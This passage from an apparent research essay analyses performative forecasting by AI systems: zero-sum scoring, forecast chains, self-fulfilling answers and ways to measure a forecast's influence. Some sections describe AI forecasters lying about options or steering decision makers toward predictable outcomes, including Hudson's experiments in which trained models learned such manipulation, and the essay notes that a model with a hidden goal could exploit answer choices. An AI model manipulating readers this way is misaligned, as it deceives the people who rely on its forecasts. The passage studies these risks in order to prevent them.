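The agency's choice no longer matters to the forecaster, so the forecaster does best by being honest about both projects. Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of being selected, because a forecaster loses nothing by lying about an option that the agency will never select.

This method requires the agency to sometimes fund the project it believes is worse. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who promised to occasionally hire the slower of two developers would not be credible. In intensive care, the method would mean denying some patients care they need. Choosing the worse option less often raises the largest possible payment without limit and slows learning. At 5%, only one decision in 20 produces evidence about B.

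Both the problem and the remedy assume a single decision maker choosing from a list of options. In the wind farm case, many investors decide separately, and no developer can make them choose at random.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson avoids the impossibility result by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's final score is its ordinary score minus the other's, or minus the average of the others' if there are more than two. The final scores always add up to zero. Suppose two forecasters agree, and one of them could steer the agency to a more predictable project. Doing so would raise both ordinary scores by the same amount, so the subtraction would cancel the gain.

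For each project, the agency uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. In the table below, both forecasters tell the truth about B, but each may lie about A.

| First forecaster on A | Second forecaster on A | Agency funds | First forecaster's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | A | −0.223 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | B | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | A | 0.223 |

When both forecasters understate A, the agency funds B, but neither forecaster gains. Either could win by telling the truth about A, so the shared lie is unstable. Exaggerating B also fails, because if both claimed 0.60, either could win by switching to the true 0.25, which would not change the agency's choice.

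Hudson's theorem concerns equilibria, in which no forecaster would gain by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that option are honest. Forecasts for other options can be false, but a very inaccurate one is risky. A rival could exaggerate how good that option is so that the decision maker chose it, then win because the rival's forecast was less wrong than the original one.

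A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for several options can choose among the options at random. It can exclude any option it finds unacceptable, which Chen and colleagues' method does not allow. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can work, so a developer is unlikely to end up with a working rule by accident.

The options have to be specific enough that the forecaster can't influence a choice within one of them. In Hudson's example, a person choosing lunch asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the forecaster can still influence the choice of dish. A longer list of options can still be practical, because the decision maker can repeatedly divide it in half and compare the halves, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

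### When one forecaster knows more

The theorem assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. An example from Chen and colleagues shows why this matters. A manager is choosing between two software developers, A and B, who have a 70% and an 80% chance of finishing on time. One forecaster knows both figures, but its rival believes A's chance is 60%. If both forecasters report honestly, the manager hires B and the forecasters tie.

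If the manager averages the two forecasts, the better-informed forecaster can lie and say that B has no chance. B's average then falls to 40%, so the manager hires A, the worse developer, whose average is 65%. The lie is never tested because B isn't hired. The better-informed forecaster is right about A and its rival is off by 10 points, so it beats its rival by 0.01 under the Brier score.

Going by the more favourable forecast would block this lie, because the rival's 80% for B would still count. But it wouldn't help if B's true chance were 75%, because the better-informed forecaster could claim 76% for A, get A hired, and win with an error of 6 points against its rival's 10.

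Two copies of one model would have nearly the same knowledge, but each might expect the other to give the same answer as itself. It would then expect a score of zero whatever it said, so it would have no reason to be honest. The theorem requires each forecaster to treat the other's answer as fixed. A training program can enforce this by holding one copy's answer constant while it adjusts the other copy.

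### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences received a forecast for every action and was more likely to choose actions whose forecasts it preferred. To create a strong incentive to manipulate the decision maker, Hudson let the training gradient include each forecast's effect on the choice of action.

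In the first experiment, models without zero-sum scoring became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, because they steered the decision maker toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. The differences were statistically significant.

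The second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate, and compared three ways of removing the behaviour:

- an exact version of zero-sum scoring, in which the rival was a fixed copy that gave identical forecasts;
- a version in which the two forecasts differed slightly, because the program randomly switched off parts of the network;
- ordinary training with a stop-gradient.

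The exact version performed about as well as the stop-gradient, as expected, since the two produce nearly identical updates. The version with slightly different forecasts removed manipulation faster and more fully than the stop-gradient and led to better decisions.

Hudson suggests two explanations for that advantage. In the first version of the paper, the explanation is that the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. In the published version, it is that the more accurate forecaster gained from having its action chosen. If the second explanation is right, the advantage came from the same incentive that makes the method fail when one forecaster knows more, and it might not carry over to forecasters whose knowledge differs widely.

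The exact version therefore adds little for a developer who can use a stop-gradient. Zero-sum scoring would be more useful for reinforcement learning, or for a model that searches for the best-scoring answer, because the subtraction changes the reward itself. Hudson's experiments didn't test either case.

### Using a later forecast as the rival

A forecast chain already contains a second forecaster. Let p be the August forecast for the wind farm and R the September forecast. If R is the true chance, the expected Brier loss is R(1 − p)² + (1 − R)p² for p and R(1 − R) for R. The difference is (p − R)², which is the usual penalty in a chain. That penalty is therefore a form of zero-sum scoring in which the August forecaster is scored against the September forecaster.

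This explains why making the event more predictable earns less in a chain than under direct grading. Some of the incentive remains because the September forecaster has read a month more news than the August forecaster. A developer who omitted the subtraction and rewarded the August forecast as if R were the true chance would bring back the full incentive to publish 0. The omission makes no difference with a stop-gradient, but it could with reinforcement learning.

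Hudson's argument suggests a better rival, a copy of the model that forecasts immediately after publication. The copy would see the published number and the same news as the August forecaster, and the developer would keep its answer secret. If the August forecast is 0, an accurate copy answers 0.20, for a penalty of 0.04. If the August forecast is 0.40, the copy also answers 0.40, and there is no penalty. The honest forecast now scores best because the two forecasts differ only if the published number is wrong.

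The copy would need to be trained separately on results or on later withheld forecasts, because a copy that just repeated the published number would make every forecast look perfect. The August forecaster also mustn't benefit from the copy's score, or it could again gain by making failure predictable. Hudson's experiments don't cover this arrangement.

The exponential rule works less well when the developer replaces the result with the September forecast, because an echo weight of 0.8 raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.9. With K at 50, the best-scoring August forecast is then 0.58 instead of 0.42. The true chance at that forecast is 0.49, so the error is nine points instead of one.

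### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Some schemes pay people according to other people's forecasts, usually because nobody can observe the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that resembles a forecast chain without a final result. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. It then uses the last forecast to score the others, paying each forecaster more the further they moved the previous forecast toward the last one.

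Such a market gives forecasters a reason to mislead whoever will grade them. Srinivasan and colleagues guard against this by paying the last few forecasters a flat fee and grading everyone else against the final forecast. Every graded forecast is therefore made several steps before the final one. By the end, the last forecaster has seen enough independent evidence for their forecast to be used in place of the actual outcome. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so nobody earns anything from the grading.

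The distance works because it makes the grader more certain. Suppose a false August forecast leads the grader, a later forecaster, to double its odds of success. A grader that would otherwise have answered 0.50 now answers 0.67, but one that would have answered 0.95 from the other evidence answers 0.97, so the lie barely changes its answer.

A forecast chain therefore involves a trade-off. Grading the August forecast against a much later one reduces the effect of an echo, but it also strengthens the incentive to influence the event itself, because less uncertainty about the event will remain by then. The market doesn't have this trade-off because its model assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome.

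Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if the forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and receive independent evidence. Copies of one model would come closer than people do to starting from the same beliefs, but their evidence would probably be less independent because they share the errors they learned in training. If every copy is biased toward yes, the last forecast will be too, and a self-resolving market has no actual result to correct it, whereas a forecast chain has one at its last link.

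### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a simpler scheme, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if several teams must guess each other's forecasts, and each expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to give.

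In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions whose results they could check. They randomly assigned some people to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on the results. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range questions that nobody can score objectively.

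This suggests that people can forecast well when their reward depends on another forecast, which is encouraging for Arun's proposal. But Srinivasan and colleagues describe the evidence on related schemes as mixed, and say that results depend on details such as whether forecasters make an effort and whether they can do well by all giving the same uninformative answer.

Copies of a language model could find such an answer more easily than separate teams of people, because each copy can predict the others without knowing anything about the event. Publishing the forecast adds another problem, because the teams' answer may help cause the result. In the bank-run example, teams could agree on either a 10% or a 90% risk, and reciprocal scoring would reward both answers equally.

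## What should a forecaster report when several forecasts would come true?

In the bank-run example, forecasts of a 10% and a 90% risk would both come true and score equally well. A forecaster therefore can't choose between them on honesty or accuracy, even though more banks would fail if it published the 90% forecast.

Choosing the forecast with the best expected score can lead to a worse outcome. If forecasts of a 20% and a 90% risk of bank failure would each come true if published, their expected Brier losses would be 0.16 and 0.09, so the 90% forecast would score better even though publishing it would cause most of the banks to fail.

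Credit ratings raise the same problem. Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2011) models a company that pays more interest when its rating falls, and a rating agency that only wants its ratings to match the risk of default. Several rating policies can then be accurate. High ratings keep interest low, so the company rarely defaults. Low ratings raise its interest and make it default sooner, which makes the low ratings accurate too. In Manso's main numerical example, the harshest accurate policy causes bankruptcy losses of about 10% of the company's assets, and the most lenient causes almost none.

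Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that people would like the forecaster to pick whichever correct forecast is better for humanity. But the forecaster would then need to know what is good for people, and a main reason for building a system that only answers questions was to avoid that requirement.

### Leaving the choice to training

A forecaster retrained on past results settles on one of the correct forecasts without anyone choosing it, and the starting forecast determines which one. Rubi and Johannes worry that nobody would know in advance which forecast that would be, but they think such a forecaster could still be safer than one that picks among correct forecasts to serve a goal.

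A forecaster that chooses by accident among forecasts that would come true can still consistently choose a bad one. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the rating agency Moody's began testing whether companies could survive the contract terms that a downgrade would trigger. Manso shows that a company can fail such a test even though it would be sound with a high rating. If the agency downgrades the company for failing, the downgrade causes it to default.

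The outcome can also depend on how readers combine forecasts. Manso proves that when two rating agencies compete to be more accurate, only the harshest accurate policy survives if lenders use the lower rating, and only the most lenient survives if they use the higher. When lenders use the lower rating, an agency that turns harsh makes the company default sooner, which makes its own rating accurate and its rival's wrong. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. Two AI forecasters could likewise end up forecasting the 90% risk if depositors always acted on the more alarming forecast.

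### Choosing by stated criteria

In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues require the program that picks the published number to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. The criteria can include how closely a forecast would match the true chance after publication, and how likely a specified harm would then be. If the developer lists a bank run as a harm, the program publishes 0.10.

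The program can also publish nothing. It withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. Suppose a bank has a 0.05 risk of a run if no forecast appears. Publishing 0.10 raises the log-odds by 0.75, and publishing 0.90 raises them by 5.1. With a threshold of 1, the program could publish the first forecast but would withhold the second.

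The order of the criteria matters. In the bridge example, the city closes the bridge to trucks if the forecast reaches 0.5, so no published number is correct. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the program can then publish roughly the number with the smallest error. In whole percentages, that is 0.49, which leaves the bridge open to trucks with a 0.7 chance of failure and is therefore 0.21 too low. Publishing 0.50 would be 0.40 too high, but the city would close the bridge to trucks and the chance of failure would fall to 0.1. The check on harm wouldn't block 0.49 if the bridge would also stay open without a forecast. To publish 0.50, the program would have to put safety ahead of accuracy.

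Manso recommends that rating agencies put accuracy first and the borrower's survival second. If a company pays its agency a small fee until the company defaults, the agency has a reason to choose the accurate rating policy that leads to the fewest defaults. A large fee would tempt the agency to inflate ratings, and Manso cites evidence that agencies did this for large issuers of mortgage-backed securities. A program avoids this conflict if it rules out inaccurate forecasts before it compares the rest by harm.

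This approach seems best when almost everyone agrees on what counts as harm, as with bank runs. It works badly for elections. If forecasts giving a candidate a 0.10 or a 0.90 chance of winning would both be self-fulfilling, whoever writes the criterion for choosing between them picks the likely winner. An audit would reveal that choice, but it wouldn't make the choice legitimate.

### Refusing to answer

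*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes withholding a prediction if a second copy of the system judges that the prediction would influence the world in a way that violates ethical guidelines, and gives elections as an example. The paper also argues that each question should have only one valid answer, because a hidden goal could influence the choice among several.

Refusing to give a forecast is a reasonable policy for elections, but a refusal can also influence events. The developer would have to refuse for all banks, not only fragile ones, to keep depositors from reading a refusal as bad news. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their check on harm assumes that withholding a forecast is the cautious option, which would not be true of a flood warning.

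### A set of probabilities as the answer

Heitzig proposes that the forecaster report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one or refusing to answer. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Publishing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that the true probability, although 0.8 is unstable, so a slightly different forecast would lead toward 0.1 or 0.9. The question gives no basis for preferring one of these numbers.

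A simple test of a reported set of probabilities is whether it contains the true chance after publication. But the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass, so the forecaster would still have to choose. The full range from 0 to 1 also always passes. And the test doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer, such as an investor who is told "10% or 90%" and acts as if the chance were 90%.

Heitzig therefore sets a stricter condition, strong self-consistency. Let f(C) be the true chance of success after readers act on the set C. The set is strongly self-consistent if

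C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

A forecaster can check this by working out the true chance that would follow from each way of narrowing the set. Together, these chances must make up exactly the original set. Readers then can't make the answer false by narrowing it, and every number in it could come about. The empty set counts as one of these narrowings and stands for giving no answer, so the set always contains the baseline, the chance of success if the forecaster says nothing.

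A forecaster can build such a set step by step. For the wind farm, where q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the set starts with the baseline, 0.30. Acting on 0.30 leads to 0.35, so 0.35 is added. Readers could now act on 0.30, on 0.35 or on both. If those who consider both use the midpoint, the results are 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3625, respectively. Further rounds add numbers that approach 0.40 but never exceed it.

Many sets may be strongly self-consistent, but there is always a smallest one, which Heitzig calls the least fixed point. This can be shown using sealed sets, meaning sets that cannot be narrowed in a way that leads to a result outside them. The full range from 0 to 1 is sealed. The numbers that all sealed sets share also form a sealed set, because any narrowing of this common part is a narrowing of every sealed set, so its result lies in all of them. Each number in the common part also results from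 some narrowing of it, since removing a number that didn't would leave a smaller sealed set, which is impossible. The common part is therefore strongly self-consistent, and every other strongly self-consistent set contains it. Heitzig gets this result from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which generalizes the argument.

Unlike the argument for a single correct forecast, this one doesn't require smooth reactions. If the bridge stays open when nobody publishes a forecast, the smallest set is 0.1 and 0.7. By reporting this set, the forecaster correctly tells readers that the chance of failure will be one or the other, depending on what the city does.

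### From the baseline to the equilibrium

The smallest set may consist of scattered points, which would be awkward to publish. Heitzig therefore also considers forecasts that must be intervals, and proves a simpler result under two assumptions. The first is that when a single number is published, the true chance changes continuously with that number and never falls as it rises. The second is that publishing an interval never leads to a chance that no number in the interval would produce if published alone.

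The answer is then an interval from the baseline to the equilibrium that someone would reach by asking repeatedly, each time publishing the chance that followed from the previous answer. For the wind farm, repeated asking leads from 0.30 to 0.40, so the forecaster publishes "30% to 40%". The resulting chance falls within that interval whether investors act on the lower end (0.35), act on the upper end (0.40) or ignore the answer (0.30).

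However, the wind farm has only one fixed point, so there was no choice between forecasts to remove. A single forecast of 0.40 would have been correct and more precise. Heitzig guarantees that the answer shrinks to one number only when publication has no effect. A developer could reserve intervals for questions with several fixed points, but would first need to know which questions have them.

In the bank-run example, a baseline risk of 0.55 gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.55, and a baseline of 0.65 gives one from 0.65 to 0.90. Heitzig thinks it is right to leave out the other equilibrium, because repeated asking from the baseline would never reach it. But when the baseline is near 0.60, a small error in estimating it would switch the answer from one interval to the other, so a model with a hidden goal could still steer the answer by slightly misstating the estimate.

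Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling number. For the startup, this set runs from 0.10 to 0.90. He leaves open which version is better.

### Is influence acceptable if nobody chooses?

Heitzig regards influence as the purpose of a forecast, since people consult a forecaster in order to act on what it tells them, so he does not try to remove it. He sees the danger in letting the forecaster choose among correct answers, because a capable system could use that choice to steer toward outcomes it prefers, such as a world that is easier to predict. A rule fixed in advance removes the choice. His rule also favors neither high nor low probabilities, so asking about failure instead of success gives one minus the probability of success.

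This is a good argument against letting a model choose, but a fixed rule still affects what happens. Heitzig assumes a baseline of 0.40 for the startup, and a founder whom wide ranges unsettle, which pulls the chance of success back toward 0.40. His formula for her reaction gives these results:

| Published answer | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |
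| Smallest set (0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40) | About 0.22 |
| Even-handed set (0.10 to 0.90) | About 0.41 |

Retraining from the baseline would lead to 0.10, while a program that counted failure as a harm would publish 0.90. The smallest set leaves the startup with just over half the chance it would have had with no forecast. The even-handed set does almost no damage, but "10% to 90%" gives the founder very little information.

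Someone also has to choose between the two versions and decide whether answers must be intervals. The people who write the rule therefore make choices that would otherwise be left to the model, as in the Scientist AI design. Heitzig suggests his rule as a criterion for that design's selection step. The main difference is that his rule ignores consequences. This is an advantage in an election, where any preference between outcomes would be partisan, but for bank runs it seems better to publish 0.10.

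### Predicting reactions to answers nobody has given

To apply the rule, the forecaster must know how readers would react to every possible answer. In whole percentages, there are 101 possible answers if the forecast is a single number, but 5,151 if it is an interval. For each event, the developer sees how readers react only to the answer it published. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

His two assumptions make the task much easier, because the forecaster then needs only the baseline and the reactions to single numbers. A developer could estimate the baseline from withheld forecasts and the reactions from past published ones. But after switching to intervals, the developer would get little new data on reactions to single numbers. The developer also couldn't use such data to test the assumption about ranges. If vague forecasts put investors off, publishing "30% to 40%" might lower the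 wind farm's chance to 28%, which is outside the interval.

Reactions to a range may be especially hard to predict when readers act on what they expect other readers to do. In experiments by Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023), reported in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, a company's prospects depended partly on how much people invested in it. Ratings affected investment mainly by changing investors' beliefs about one another, and less by changing their beliefs about the company. Investors have a harder time guessing what others will do from a range than from a single number, so the same range might produce different results in different groups.

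Sets are also hard to score, because standard scoring rules need one probability. Heitzig avoids this by scoring a neural network's prediction instead. The network predicts the chance of success after each possible answer, and a separate search uses those predictions to construct the set. Once the developer publishes the set, the network's prediction for that set is scored against the outcome. For example, if investors go by the midpoint of "30% to 40%", the network should predict a 0.375 chance of success.

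Heitzig adds that training must not adjust the network based on how it influences which set the search finds. A stop-gradient can ensure this, but not if the developer uses reinforcement learning or chooses among versions of the network by their scores on published answers.

### Grading one set against another

A forecast chain adds a difficulty, because the August answer has to be graded against a September answer. Suppose the model publishes "30% to 40%" in August, investors go by the midpoint, and no other news arrives. The wind farm's chance is then 0.375, which becomes the baseline in September. The September interval runs from 0.375 to 0.40, and the October one from about 0.394 to 0.40.

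An honest single forecast equals the average of the values the next forecast might take, but the lower end of this interval rises even without news. If the developer trained the August interval to match the September one, its lower end would rise from 0.30 to 0.375, and further training would shrink the interval to the single value 0.40. The same training would shrink the interval to 0.10 for a bank with a baseline risk of 0.55 and to 0.90 for one with a baseline of 0.65. The starting point would again determine which single forecast the model published, so reporting a set would not have solved the problem.

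Comparing the network's internal predictions, and leaving the intervals out of the grading, would be safer. Each link would then compare two single probabilities, as in an ordinary chain, and the search would construct the interval afterwards. The August prediction would have to allow for the answers the model will publish in September and October, since those will change the wind farm's chance again. The August interval could also still influence the September prediction.

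## How can a developer measure whether forecasts are fulfilling themselves?

All the remedies so far depend on how readers react to a forecast and how much of it a later forecaster repeats, so a developer has to measure both. Self-fulfilling forecasts do well when compared with results, so that comparison alone can't identify them.

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) gives an example from a public employment service. An algorithm predicts who will be out of work for a long time, and caseworkers save the best training places for people at moderate risk. People with high risk scores get no training and stay unemployed, so their scores remain accurate, but "for the wrong reason". Zezulka and Genin consider this more insidious than a self-defeating forecast, which produces errors that somebody may notice.

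### Perfect calibration without foresight

A forecaster is calibrated if events with a forecast of 0.30 happen 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other forecast value. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always become calibrated efficiently, even if people react abruptly to its forecasts. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed in 1954 that suitable forecasts exist, but not how to find them.

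One method adds up past errors, giving the most weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. For each new event, it looks for a forecast at which the weighted positive and negative errors cancel out. As with a stable mixture, the developer then picks at random among the versions from all n rounds. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would if nobody read the forecasts.

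These forecasts can also pass stricter tests. A tester could look only at offshore wind farms, for example, or give more weight to higher forecasts, and check that the errors still average zero. But Perdomo shows that passing such tests doesn't make a forecast informative. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the true chance p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Then no forecast can match the true chance. But a forecaster can flip a coin each time to decide whether to publish 0.50 or 0.5001. The event happens 51% of the time after the first number and 49.01% after the second, so the average forecast equals the average result.

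| Published forecast | True chance | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 or 0.5001, by coin flip | 0.50 on average | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As the two numbers get closer together, the coin-flipping forecaster passes every bounded test that varies smoothly with the forecast. A tester could find the one-point errors by separating the forecasts of 0.50 from those of 0.5001, but would need about 10,000 of each to do so reliably. Yet the forecasts explain none of the variation in the results. Their loss of 0.25 equals the outcome's variance and is the highest that any fixed forecast could have.

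Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should steer events, in this example by publishing 0 or 1. A developer who wants honest forecasts is trying to prevent that steering. The published number almost completely determines the chance of the event in the example, but every forecast is within one point of the truth. To detect the influence, the developer has to compare outcomes for the same kind of event after different forecasts, or after no forecast.

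### Publishing at random

The most direct test of the outcome route is a randomised trial. The developer makes a forecast for every question, randomly chooses which forecasts to publish, and compares how often the events happen in the published and unpublished groups. If the developer already withholds whole questions for training, those can serve as the comparison group.

For the wind farm, the success rate is 30% without a published forecast and 35% after a published forecast of 0.30. With n projects in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

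√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / n] = √(0.4375 / n)

At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of finding it, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

n = 2.80² × 0.4375 / 0.05² = 1,372

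The developer needs about 1,400 questions in each group to detect a five-point difference. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many. If retraining has already brought the forecast to 0.40, the comparison is between 30% and 40%, and about 350 questions in each group are enough. A developer who withholds only one question in ten would need about 740 withheld and 6,640 published questions to detect the original five-point difference.

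*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) studies a similar trial in which researchers randomly assign each case a yes or no prediction. Its formula for the minimum sample size gives only 674 questions per group to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 35% one. At that size, the expected difference is exactly at the threshold for significance, so the trial would miss the effect about half the time. The paper also describes "regions of indistinguishability", meaning effects too small to detect with the available number of cases. Even with 10,000 questions per group, a developer could reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 points or more around a 30% success rate.

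They found no dataset made for studying such effects, so they used data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected whether shoppers clicked on men's items (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect for women's items (p = 0.87). The effect for men's items was so small that it showed up in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 recommendations. This gives an idea of how much data it can take to detect a weak influence, although the influence tested was page position, not a forecast.

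A developer can also randomise the published number itself. Suppose the honest forecast is 0.40, and the developer publishes 0.35 for half of the projects and 0.45 for the other half. If 37.5% of the first group and 42.5% of the second succeed, the slope of the response function is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. The slope is more useful than knowing only that forecasts influence outcomes, because it determines whether retraining converges and how much a model could gain by being dishonest. The drawbacks are that the trial needs about 1,500 projects in each group and that every published number is slightly false.

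A more honest version is possible with language models, because they often give different numbers when asked the same question several times. The developer could publish one of these answers at random and record the others. If the answers typically differ from their average by 0.05, about 3,000 questions would be enough to detect a slope of 0.5.

Without randomisation, a difference in success rates before and after a developer starts publishing could come from the forecasts or from something else, such as a change in interest rates. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) separates the two causes by assigning different predictions to different groups of cases and swapping them at regular intervals. A general trend affects both groups, while an effect of the predictions moves between groups with each swap. In simulations where the predictions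 had no influence, the method still gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs, despite a significance threshold of 1%. A developer who alternates publication between regions should therefore first try the analysis on data from before any forecast was published.

### Why old records usually aren't enough

A developer who can't run a trial may hope to find the influence in existing records. The difficulty is that a model usually calculates its forecast from information that also predicts the event. Suppose a score x sums up how promising each wind farm is, and the model always publishes p = x. The records could come from either of two worlds:

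- Nobody reacts to the forecast, and the true chance is x.
- Investors react strongly, and the true chance is 0.5x + 0.5p.

Because the published forecast p always equals the score x, 40% of the projects with a score of 0.40 succeed in both worlds, and the records look the same. The success rates differ only if the developer publishes a forecast other than the score. For example, if it publishes 0.60 for projects with a score of 0.40, 40% succeed in the first world and 50% in the second. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that if the forecast is a fixed function of the inputs, no amount of data can identify its effect without further assumptions.

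Comparing events with high forecasts to events with low ones doesn't help either. A good forecaster gives higher numbers to events that are more likely anyway, so this comparison can make forecasts appear to influence events even when nobody reads them.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose "predicting from predictions". The developer trains a second model to predict the outcome from both the original inputs and the published forecast, then asks it what would have happened after a different forecast. They describe three situations in which this can work:

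- The forecast has a random component, as in the trials above.
- The forecast depends on the inputs in a more complicated way than the event does. If success rises in a straight line with x but the forecast also contains x², any curve in the success rates must come from people's reactions to the forecast.
- The forecast takes only a few values. If the developer rounds to the nearest ten points, projects at 0.349 and 0.351 are almost identical, but readers see 0.30 for one and 0.40 for the other.

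Tests of the approach used US census data with simulated effects of predictions added. In each of the three situations, the second model predicted outcomes under new forecasts about as well as a model trained directly on those outcomes. When the forecast was a fixed linear function of the inputs, including it made the second model worse.

Of the three situations, rounding seems the most practical for a developer with old records, although only questions near a rounding boundary are useful. The second situation requires knowing that the event depends on the inputs in a simple way, and that claim would be hard to defend for an election. All three require a record of what the model published, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely include one.

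*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) identifies conditions under which researchers can estimate a digital platform's effect on its users without randomisation, by modelling how consumption changes over time. A similar analysis might be possible for a forecast that the developer updates weekly, but the result would depend on assumptions about how quickly readers react.

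### Asking readers before they see the forecast

In some cases, a developer can find out how readers would have acted without a forecast by asking them before they see it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, treat the world with published predictions and the world without them as two domains. They prove that inputs and outcomes from one domain aren't enough to measure the difference between the two without further assumptions or more data. They propose measuring, in both domains, the action through which a prediction affects the outcome. For example, a doctor can write down an intended treatment before seeing the patient's risk score, then make the final choice after seeing it.

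Suppose the wind farm's success depends on whether a lead investor joins. Projects with a lead investor succeed 60% of the time, and those without one succeed 20% of the time. Before seeing the forecast, lead investors say they would join 25% of the projects. After seeing a forecast of 0.40, they join 50% of the projects.

| | Share with a lead investor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the forecast (from stated intentions) | 25% | 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 30% |
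| With the forecast | 50% | 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 40% |

The estimated effect of publication is therefore ten points, even though every project received a published forecast. The calculation assumes that the forecast affects success only through the lead investor, and that nothing else influences both the investor's decision and the project's success. If lead investors pick projects that would have done well anyway, the method exaggerates the effect. Investors also may not do what they said they would.

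### Removing the forecast from the later forecaster's sources

The evidence route is much easier to test, because the developer can rerun the later forecaster as often as it likes. No published study appears to have run such a test on a forecast chain, so the method described here is a proposal.

In September, the developer saves everything the model reads about the wind farm. It then makes a second copy of those sources without any trace of the August forecast, including quotations, stored notes and market prices that may have absorbed it. The same model makes a September forecast from each copy, many times over, and the developer averages the answers. If p is the August forecast, F the average answer with all the sources and R the average answer with the forecast removed, the echo weight is

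w = (F − R) / (p − R)

If the August forecast was 0.60 and the two averages are 0.50 and 0.40, the echo weight is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. The estimate becomes unreliable when p is close to R, so the developer should fit a single value of w to many questions. If p typically differs from R by 0.10, and random variation in F − R is about 0.05 per question, 100 questions are enough to estimate w to within about 0.10. The test affects nobody outside the company, and the developer doesn't have to wait for any result.

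The hardest part is deciding what to remove. If a newspaper reports that a bank joined the project after reading the forecast, the developer should delete only the forecast's number and keep the bank's decision, which is real evidence. A market price combines the August forecast with what traders know from other sources, so deleting the price removes that other information too. Part of the change in the September forecast would then come from the lost information, and the developer could mistake that part for an echo.

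Changing the number instead of deleting it partly avoids this problem. The developer could replace the August forecast with 0.40 in one copy of the sources and 0.80 in another. If the September forecasts average 0.44 and 0.60, the echo weight is 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4. This test doesn't measure how far the August forecast moved the market price. The developer could measure that with a randomised trial, by comparing prices for questions whose forecasts were published with prices for questions whose forecasts were withheld.

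Existing forecasting systems do something similar for other purposes. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* has a setting that includes or omits the crowd's estimate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a regression that predicts results from a weighted average of the market price and a language model's forecast. On a benchmark of liquid markets, where the price was more accurate, the regression still gave the model's forecast about a third of the weight. These comparisons measure how useful each source is, but not how much of a model's own earlier forecast it repeats.

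Removing sources also can't erase an August number that the September model learned in training, so the developer would need to run the test on a version whose training text ended before August.

A high echo weight may be justified if the August number made the September forecasts more accurate. Once the results arrive, the developer should compare the accuracy of the September forecasts made with that number to the accuracy of those made without it.

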